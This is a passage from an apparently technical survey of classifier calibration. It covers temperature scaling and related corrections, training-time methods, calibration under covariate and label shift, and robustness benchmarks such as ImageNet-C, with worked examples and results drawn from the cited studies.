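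The paper by Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a standard concern. A 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks, and LeNet-5, a small network of an older design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049 on CIFAR-100. The 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, and most of the other networks tested fell between 0.04 and 0.10. ECE increased with more layers, wider layers, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration. Their finding also doesn't hold for all later models, some of which are underconfident.

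Model size cannot fully explain overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which even simple regression models with few parameters relative to the amount of data are overconfident.

Stopping training earlier helps calibration but may reduce accuracy. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found across several image and language models that late training adds little accuracy and a good deal of calibration error. They keep an early copy of the model and penalize the final model for drifting too far from the early copy's predictions. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prefer to keep training. They split the log loss into calibration and refinement terms and found that the two reach their minimums at different times, so stopping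 when the total is lowest minimizes neither. Since a later correction can repair calibration but not refinement, they recommend stopping when the loss after correction is lowest. On three image benchmarks this usually gave a lower final loss than the ordinary rule, but on small tabular datasets the results were too noisy to tell.

### Temperature scaling

The correction in that experiment was temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibrating networks. It works as follows.

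1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Run it on labeled held-out examples, which played no part in training, and record the logits.
3. Find the number $T > 0$, called the temperature, that gives the lowest log loss on these examples when it divides all the logits:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \operatorname{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i}$$

4. In use, divide the logits of every new input by $T^*$ before applying softmax.

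A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

The label is "vehicle" in every row, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest. Accuracy stays the same too.

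Suppose the network gives these three logits, in varying order, to each of 1,000 held-out images. If the top class is correct for 629 of them, the second for 231 and the third for 140, the fitted temperature is 2, because log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these frequencies. Real logits vary from image to image, so a single temperature has to be a compromise.

Clarté and colleagues tried a different rule, choosing the temperature that makes average confidence equal accuracy on held-out data. The two rules gave nearly the same results on eight pairs of network and image benchmark. For VGG19 on CIFAR-100, log loss gave a temperature of 2.14 and their rule gave 2.28, reducing ECE from 0.199 to 0.053 and 0.048 respectively. All eight pairs needed temperatures above 1, which means the networks were overconfident.

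Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove several properties of temperature scaling that users had mostly assumed. The loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a search for the best temperature cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. For any single input, a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even by almost any reasonable measure, including entropy. This may not hold for probabilities averaged across inputs, and changing the temperature can shift each class's average probability in unexpected ways.

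Temperature scaling is provably the only linear correction of the logits that never changes a label, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities. A more flexible method that never changes a label must therefore be nonlinear.

Fitting the temperature fails when the held-out set contains no errors. Larger logits then always lower the loss, as they do late in training, and the best temperature is zero, which gives every prediction full confidence. This is likely when the held-out set is small and the classifier is accurate. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so the correction can never add confidence, or adding a mild penalty to the fit.

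A single temperature also cannot correct errors that run in opposite directions, such as those Kull and colleagues found after scaling, when the probabilities for one class were too high and those for another too low. With two classes, a probability of 0.5 also stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. This limitation probably mattered in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which used collections of decision trees to predict which customers would leave a phone company. The models were trained with extra weight on the rarer class, which tends to inflate the probabilities for that class, including those near 0.5. Temperature scaling failed to correct the models' probabilities, while isotonic regression, a more flexible method, gave the best result for four of the five models.

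### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Three older methods for two-class problems adjust the probability of one class, here called positive. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to held-out data and replaces the logit $z$ of the positive class with $az + b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. The constant $b$ lets Platt scaling change a probability of 0.5, which makes it better suited to unbalanced classes.

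Histogram binning divides the held-out predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the observed frequency of positives in that bin, without assuming anything about the shape of the error. If 200 held-out cases have probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, and 140 of them are positive, every later case in that range gets 0.70. The method can therefore discard useful distinctions, such as the difference between a case at 0.81 and one at 0.89.

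Isotonic regression chooses the bin boundaries from the data so that a higher original probability never receives a lower corrected one. Suppose three neighboring groups of 100 cases each, ordered from lowest to highest original probability, have positive rates of 55%, 72% and 68%. The drop from the second group to the third breaks this rule, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both a corrected probability of 70%.

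More flexible correction methods need more held-out data. Histogram binning estimates each bin's frequency from only the cases in that bin, so with 50 cases and a true frequency of 0.80, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.06 by chance alone. Platt scaling needs less data because it uses all the cases to estimate just two parameters, but if the true error doesn't follow Platt's curve, more data won't make the curve fit.

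With more than two classes, developers can fit one such correction per class and rescale the results to sum to one, though this may change some predicted labels. They can also extend Platt scaling to vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor and constant, or to matrix scaling, which computes each new logit from all the old ones and needs $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes. Guo and colleagues compared these methods by ECE with 15 bins. The table shows some of their results.

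| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| Birds (200 species), ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.211 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.048 | Fit failed |
| News articles (20 topics), DAN | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.091 |

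Matrix scaling did worst on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100 it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and it left the network less calibrated than before. Vector scaling did about as well as temperature scaling, because the factors it learned for each class were almost equal.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of their 15 image tests and none of their four text tests. Their claim that it beat every other method on images is therefore a little too strong. But temperature scaling was rarely far behind the best method, and it takes a fraction of a second to fit.

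### Do more elaborate corrections help?

Top-label ECE can reward corrections that discard information. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score instead, in nearly 2,000 experiments that each paired one trained model with one dataset. It compared dozens of corrections by win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats.

The benefit of correction depended heavily on the kind of model. In 832 two-class experiments with older models on tabular data, correction hardly mattered, as the best method won about 60% of its comparisons and uncorrected models won about 50%. In 20 experiments with image classifiers and several classes, uncorrected models won less than 20% of their comparisons.

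Structured matrix scaling did best on that benchmark, at close to 95%. It fits as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but penalizes large adjustments, based on the number of classes and held-out cases. Ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. A flexible correction can therefore beat a single temperature if something keeps it from fitting noise. The same researchers created both the benchmark and structured matrix scaling, so an independent test would be useful.

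Matrix methods were too slow to test on ImageNet because they would need about a million numbers for its 1,000 classes. The best method on the eight ImageNet models was a simple extension of temperature scaling that mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. Temperature scaling itself beat every method that corrected the classes one by one.

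Binning methods scored well on ECE but often gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Temperature scaling remains a reasonable first choice for an image classifier, and the penalized methods are worth trying when the probabilities of the less likely classes matter.

### Changing the training instead

Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Three of the best known change the targets or the loss.

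Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class below 1. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.933 and each of the others gets 0.033. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by 3.3. A larger gap increases the loss, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow endlessly.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by $(1 - p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class and $\gamma$ is often 2. Examples that the network already gets right with high confidence then count for very little. Focal loss isn't a proper score, because stating the true probability doesn't always minimize the expected loss. When $\gamma$ is 2 and a yes-or-no event has a true chance of 0.80, the expected loss is lowest at a stated probability of about 0.63. This push toward lower confidence offsets the network's overconfidence,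 but the two need not cancel exactly.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their targets in the same proportion. A blend of 70% vehicle and 30% bicycle has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so the network learns to give intermediate probabilities to blended images. Mixup also affects several other safety measures.

To build an ensemble, the developer trains several networks from different random starting points, without changing the targets, and averages their probabilities. If three networks give "vehicle" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.32, the average is 0.75, so disagreement lowers the confidence. According to the literature review in *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), the 2017 paper that introduced deep ensembles found them at least as well calibrated as more complicated methods that use probability distributions over a network's weights.

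But averaging does not guarantee calibration. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, so if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than the average member, the ensemble must be underconfident. A developer may therefore need to fit a temperature to the ensemble as well. Five networks also take about five times as much compute to train and run as one.

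*h-calibration* (2025) objects that training-time methods require retraining, tend to lower accuracy and lack a proven link to measures of calibration. The accuracy objection applies less to ensembles, which usually gain accuracy from averaging. In their paper on early stopping, Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues in which changing the training loss improved calibration before a correction such as temperature scaling, but not after it. If that holds generally, a developer who plans to fit a temperature anyway gains little calibration from changing the loss.

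### What VOLTA adds

*VOLTA* (the name of both the paper and its method) studies auxiliary losses, extra terms added to the ordinary log loss. Its classifier compares an image's features with one learned prototype per class. Ray and Srivastava removed four auxiliary losses one at a time and retrained the model on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds.

| Version | ECE |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0244 |
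| Without the term that separates the top two classes | 0.0225 |
| Without the term for reconstructing prototypes | 0.0235 |
| Without the term that spreads prototypes apart | 0.0232 |
| Without the term that groups images of one class | 0.0238 |
| With a shallower network | 0.0324 |
| Without any temperature | 0.0385 |

None of the four terms made a detectable difference, though three seeds could easily miss a small effect. Using fewer layers or omitting the temperature seemed to do more harm, but with so few runs, neither change in ECE was statistically significant.

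The paper also compares a simplified VOLTA, without the extra terms, with ten existing methods. In its main table for CIFAR-10, VOLTA has an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.027 for temperature scaling and 0.019 for averaging ten runs with random parts of the network switched off. On CIFAR-100, VOLTA had 0.017 and the most accurate of the other methods had 0.031. On precomputed features from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, another method did slightly better than VOLTA, with 0.023 against VOLTA's 0.026.

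This comparison is weak evidence for the method. On the image benchmarks, VOLTA used features from a network already trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, while its rivals were trained only on 40,000 small images for CIFAR-10 and 45,000 for CIFAR-100. The abstract also conflicts with the table, because the range it gives for the rivals, 0.044 to 0.102, excludes the two results just quoted. And the paper concludes that adjusting the temperature after training is essential, but a version it describes as lacking this adjustment reached an ECE of 0.0072, better than the full model.

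VOLTA shows that four additions to one kind of classifier were unnecessary on one small benchmark. It did not test label smoothing, focal loss, mixup or deep ensembles, so it does not show whether those are worth using. *CalArena* is much better evidence on how simple methods compare with elaborate ones, but it covers only corrections made after training.

### The held-out data set the limit

Every fitted correction relies on the classifier being right about as often in use as it was on similar held-out cases. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that their training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution.

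Suppose a hospital fits a temperature of 2 on images from its old scanner, where predictions with the logits 4, 2 and 1 are right 63% of the time. It then buys a new scanner, and predictions with the same logits are right only 45% of the time. The classifier will still report a confidence of 0.629, because the correction depends only on the logits. Corrections often fail this way when the inputs change, and a more flexible method fitted to the old images would have the same problem.

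The held-out cases also have to be new to the classifier. A network may make almost no errors on its training examples, so a temperature fitted to them would be too low and could add to the overconfidence it was meant to remove. A hospital correcting for the new scanner therefore needs reliably labeled images from that scanner that were not used in training, and enough of them to include some of the classifier's mistakes.

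## Calibration when the inputs change

As with the two scanners earlier, a classifier's confidence may match its accuracy only on average over easier and harder inputs. If the mix of inputs changes, the two averages may no longer match, even though the classifier is the same. Good calibration on one distribution therefore does not guarantee good calibration on another.

### Covariate shift and label shift

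Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of each class for a given input stays the same. With $s$ for the source distribution, where the developer fitted the classifier, and $t$ for the target distribution, where people use it,

$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose a classifier of road scenes gives a confidence of 0.80 to some daytime and night images. It classifies 90% of these daytime images correctly, and 50% of the night ones. If three quarters of the images are from daytime, its accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated at that confidence. For a customer who drives mostly at night, three quarters may be night images, in which case its accuracy at the same confidence is 60%.

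Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before:

$$P_s(Y) \neq P_t(Y), \qquad P_s(X \mid Y) = P_t(X \mid Y)$$

*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a flu outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but a patient with flu is as likely to cough as before.

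A change in the inputs can have a large effect on calibration. Suppose a classifier is calibrated at a clinic where half of the patients have a disease, and it moves to a clinic where 10% have it. At both clinics, the classifier gives a disease probability of 0.80 to 16% of the patients with the disease and 4% of the healthy ones. Of the patients given that probability, 80% have the disease at the first clinic, but only about 31% have it at the second.

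| Group of patients | With the disease | Healthy | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old clinic, all 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Old clinic, probability 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| New clinic, all 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| New clinic, probability 0.80 | 16 | 36 | 31% |

If the new class frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which Zhang and colleagues use in their work on label shift. Each class gets a weight $w_k = P_t(Y=k)/P_s(Y=k)$, and the corrected probability is

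$$p_t(k \mid x) = \frac{w_k\, p_s(k \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_s(j \mid x)}$$

Here the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for its absence, so 0.80 becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31. The correction also changes the predicted label from "disease" to "healthy," which temperature scaling could not do because it never changes a label.

A correction for one kind of shift can be wrong for the other. Corrections for covariate shift assume that the chance of each class given the input stays the same, but at the new clinic the same symptoms indicate the disease less often than before. Both kinds of shift can also occur together, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner and starts to admit different patients.

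Covariate shift does not always harm calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for a classifier to stay as well calibrated as it was: among inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities, the average true chance of each class must be the same in the source and the target. In the road example, the classifier stays as well calibrated at 0.80 if daytime images still make up three quarters of the images with that confidence, however much the other images change. A classifier that gave every input its true class probabilities would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, but real classifiers only approximate those probabilities.

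### Early evidence from distorted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind compared methods for estimating uncertainty on increasingly shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion increased.

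Temperature scaling fitted to clean images gave a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose considerably as the distortion grew. It was still better than no correction on the two image benchmarks. Ovadia and colleagues also tested click prediction on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, simulating shift by replacing some of the categories that describe an advertisement with random ones. Under this shift, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network.

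Ensembles of ten networks did best on most of the datasets, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters per layer did no better than the original under medium and heavy distortion, so the advantage doesn't come from size alone. A likely reason is that the networks in an ensemble make more varied predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the average confidence. But ensembles also became less well calibrated as the shift increased.

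Better calibration on clean data usually did not lead to better calibration on shifted data. This result comes from comparing methods on the same kind of network, and a comparison of different kinds of network two years later had a different result.

### Newer architectures hold up better

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it, including ImageNet-C, a standard collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur and compression. Calibration again worsened as the damage increased, but more slowly for two families that don't use convolution, the operation older image networks use to compute features from small neighborhoods of pixels. These were vision transformers (ViT), which divide an image into patches and relate every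 patch to every other, and MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches. The difference remained after temperature scaling.

In most model families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also tended to have the best combinations on naturally shifted images, including drawings and sculptures of the same classes.

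The amount of pretraining, the initial training on a large general collection, did not explain the differences. Minderer and colleagues increased the pretraining set for one convolutional network from 1.3 million images to 300 million, and its ECE on clean images after temperature scaling was 0.0185 at both sizes. They suspect that architecture matters most, although the model families also differ in other ways.

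Shift also makes calibration harder to compare. Minderer and colleagues show that sampling error inflates the ECE more when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%, so corruption can raise the measured ECE just by lowering accuracy. They use 40,000 test images and 100 bins, or 400 images per bin. In a bin where a perfectly calibrated network is right half the time, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.02 between confidence and accuracy. Small differences in ECE between networks on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

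### Underconfidence that offsets the shift

Some later networks are underconfident, unlike the ones that made overconfidence a concern. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared one network from each of three earlier families (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) and three later ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, while EVA and BEiT are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

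Hekler and colleagues fitted the corrections to 10% of ImageNet's validation images and tested the networks on the remaining 90% and on 97 shifted datasets:

- 95 versions of ImageNet-C, made with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs that other researchers had gathered by the original collection procedure.
- ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

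On clean images, the later networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. The later networks were underconfident, which temperature scaling corrects easily with a temperature below 1. Scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

As the corruption grew, ECE rose for the earlier networks, as in previous studies, but fell for the uncorrected later networks. On ImageNet-V2, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on clean ImageNet for the later networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the earlier ones. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the later networks' ECE stayed about the same, with ConvNeXt's falling slightly.

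This improvement is partly a coincidence. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which pushes a network toward overconfidence and can therefore improve the calibration of one that starts out underconfident. Suppose a network is right about 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 0.77. Corruption lowers its accuracy by 26 points, to 60%, and its confidence by 0.17, to 0.60. The two now match only because the network's initial underconfidence happened to equal the difference between the two drops. If someone had first corrected its confidence on clean images to 0.86, the same corruption would have lowered it to 0.69, leaving the network overconfident by 0.09.

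Hekler and colleagues found this effect in practice. Temperature scaling helped the later networks on clean and mildly corrupted images, but at the two highest severities it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. The three more flexible corrections also worsened EVA's calibration there. Correction hurt both EVA and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, while on ImageNet-V2 it hurt EVA but helped ConvNeXt.

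Coincidence does not explain everything, because confidence also rose less relative to accuracy in the later networks than in the earlier ones. Even after correction, the later networks had a lower ECE under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for uses that need reliable confidence. That seems reasonable if most images will resemble the clean ones, but the results on ImageNet-A show that the correction can make calibration worse when images differ from them.

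The study cannot show why the later networks are underconfident, because it did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularization, which Hekler and colleagues list as possible causes. Pretraining on a larger collection cannot by itself explain the underconfidence, since their ViT had it too. Label smoothing and mixup, which both discourage high confidence, are plausible contributors.

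### A reversal on medical images

The same study then trained ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT further on four collections of medical images: 780 breast ultrasounds, more than 5,000 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections. This reverses the earlier ImageNet finding that some non-convolutional families were the best calibrated.

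Hekler and colleagues also found the reverse pattern under shift. When they applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin photographs, such as black corners and stray characters like those in real clinical images, every network's ECE rose with its error rate, including ConvNeXt's and BEiT's. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy.

Hekler and colleagues conclude that the good results on corrupted ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, rather than from the architecture. This is hard to reconcile with Minderer and colleagues' finding that a more than 200-fold increase in pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration. The similarity of the images may matter more than their number, but neither study tested this directly. Hekler and colleagues also suggest that convolution suits medical images because signs of disease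 are often small and local, which is plausible but untested.

Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections on the medical images, although more flexible methods had done better on clean ImageNet. Smaller held-out sets may be one reason, since flexible corrections need more data. The ultrasound collection is so small that its ECE values are only rough estimates. A hospital therefore can't rely on ImageNet rankings to choose either a network or a correction.

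### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite and aerial images, gives the clearest example of a correction that has no effect when the inputs change. The team trained only a simple final layer on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on general photographs, and one was a baseline with random features. The tests added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

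On clean images, the satellite encoders had an average ECE of 0.034 and the general ones 0.038. The table shows the averages at the third level of cloud, where accuracy across all 16 encoders had fallen from 84% to 34%.

| Pretraining | ECE, clean | ECE under cloud, uncorrected | ECE under cloud, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| General photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

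Lehmann and colleagues fitted each temperature to 400 clean images. The classifiers were already nearly calibrated on those images, so the correction probably left the probabilities almost unchanged.

Other methods gave limited help. Ensembles of five final layers reduced the ECE somewhat at this level of cloud, but for one encoder they increased it by 0.027 at the highest level. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A satellite operator would have to know how often clouds occur to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

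The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Minderer and colleagues found that the best networks on clean images mostly stayed the best. The two results may not conflict, because the networks in that study covered a much wider range of quality, and the order of 16 encoders that nearly tie on clean images may depend largely on noise.

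The satellite encoders may have larger errors because their features change too little when the inputs are corrupted. Their features stayed more similar to the clean ones than the general encoders' features did, which could keep confidence high while accuracy fell. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because the two groups also differ in architecture and size, and one encoder with very stable features was the least overconfident of all. They also trained only the final layers, so fully retrained networks may behave differently.

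### Adjusting to new class frequencies

Label shift is easier to correct than cloud because it changes only one number per class, the class's frequency. These frequencies can be estimated without labels from the new setting, for example by the repeated reweighting described earlier, which needs full-vector calibration.

Another uses the classifier's error rates and works even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier flagged 90% of the patients with a disease and 20% of the healthy ones at the old clinic, and it flags 27% of all patients at the new one. If $\pi$ is the share of new patients with the disease, then

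$$0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1 - \pi) = 0.27$$

so $\pi$ is 0.1. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations based on the table of how often the classifier confuses each class with each other one.

Popordanoska and colleagues use such estimates to measure calibration in the new setting. They weight each labeled case from the old setting by its class and recompute the frequencies in each bin. In the example of the two clinics, among the 100 patients given a probability of 0.80, the 80 with the disease count as 16 and the 20 healthy ones as 36. The estimated frequency of disease is again 31%, so the classifier overstates their risk by 49 percentage points. In tests with several image and text datasets, the estimates were generally close to the true calibration error and improved when the researchers supplied the true class weights.

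All of this assumes that the inputs within each class look the same as before and that no new class has appeared. If the new clinic also uses a different scanner, the classifier may flag 30% of healthy patients instead of 20%, and the equation then gives a wrong answer without warning.

### Adjusting to new inputs

For covariate shift, the standard method is importance weighting, which makes the old labeled data count as if they had the new mix of inputs. Each old input $x$ gets the weight $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x)$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, restate the result behind it. For any loss $\ell$ and any correction $g$ of the classifier's score $S$,

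$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(g(S), Y)] = \mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(g(S), Y)]$$

Fitting a temperature to the weighted old data therefore gives the same value as fitting it to labeled new data, apart from sampling error. In the road example, daytime images at confidence 0.80 get a weight of 1/3 and night images a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy is 0.75 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.60, which matches the accuracy the customer will see.

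The developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of both, an old image to which this classifier assigns a 75% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The method requires unlabeled new inputs and old data that contain every kind of new input, and the probability of each class given the input must not have changed. If night images made up 0.1% of the old data and 75% of the new, each old night image would get a weight of 750, and the result would depend mostly on a handful of images. If the old data contained no images with heavy cloud, weighting could not correct for the gap.

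The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues avoids these weights. It builds on their condition for calibration to survive a shift and adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

1. Train an extra output layer on the labeled source data to estimate the true class probabilities of each input.
2. Group the source inputs and the unlabeled target inputs by the classifier's confidence.
3. In each group, compare the average estimate for the source inputs with the average for the target inputs.
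4. Train the classifier to make these averages equal, so that inputs with the same confidence have about the same chance of being right in both settings.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digits, two handwritten (MNIST and USPS) and one of photographed house numbers (SVHN). They used two collections as the source and the third as the target. The table gives the ECE for three of the nine combinations. TransCal uses importance weighting, DRL optimizes for unfavorable distributions, and PseudoCal blends images to imitate the target data. The last column gives the results of a correction that had access to target labels.

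| Target and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| USPS, ResNet-20 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

The new method did best in most combinations, but its lead over the next best was often small. Its ECE of 0.215 on house numbers is still far too high for a decision that depends on confidence, and using target labels reduced it to 0.010. Like importance weighting, the method assumes that the chance of each class given the input is unchanged. It also depends on an output layer trained only on source labels, and that layer may be wrong about the target inputs for the same reasons as the classifier.

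A developer who can't foresee the new inputs can't use any of these methods. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that needs no examples of the new inputs. It removes fine detail from some of the training images so that the network relies more on shapes. When a training step would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images, the method removes the part of the step that would do so. On tissue images from different hospitals, it reduced one measure of calibration error by 40%. The method is based on the assumption that shift mainly alters fine detail, as noise does. It may help less with images obscured by a broad cloud with soft edges, which also hides the shapes.

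### What only labels can settle

Unlabeled inputs can show that something has changed, but not how the correct labels have changed. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without an assumption about the kind of shift, no procedure can guarantee calibration from old labeled data and new unlabeled data alone. They construct two possible new settings whose unlabeled data look identical, and any procedure has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. It recommends stating the assumed kind of shift before relying on a method that uses no new labels, and otherwise checking a labeled sample from the new setting.

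A simple correction may need only a small labeled sample. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that grade other models' answers and state a probability that each answer is correct. They moved corrections between eight kinds of task, such as arithmetic and summarization. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm at a rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labeled answers from the new task.

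These graders were unusually easy to improve. In the main experiment, their average Brier score on the new tasks was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that a constant probability of 0.5 would have scored. An accurate image classifier might make no mistakes on 16 labeled images, so its developer would need a larger sample to fit a temperature.

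## Consistency under small changes to the input

An evaluator needs correct labels to check a classifier's calibration on new inputs. Consistency is cheaper to check, because it only takes a comparison between the classifier's label for an input and its label for a slightly changed copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define perturbation robustness as the probability that the label stays the same under a small change of a kind that occurs in ordinary use. For a classifier $f$, inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and small changes $\varepsilon$ from a set $\mathcal{E}$, it is

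$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\bigr)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is the average accuracy on inputs damaged by corruptions $c$ from a set $C$, such as fog or blur:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl(f(c(x)) = y\bigr)\right]$$

Adversarial robustness is the accuracy under the worst change $\delta$ whose size stays within a small budget $b$:

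$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl(f(x+\delta) = y\bigr)$$

As written, this last formula applies the same worst-case change to every input. Attackers usually tailor the change to each image, which can only lower the accuracy further.

The formula for perturbation robustness does not include the correct label $y$, so a classifier that labels a dog "cat" both before and after a slight change in brightness is consistent on that image, although it is wrong both times.

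### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure corruption robustness. For each of its 15 kinds of corruption, the evaluator adds up a network's error rates at the five levels of severity and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

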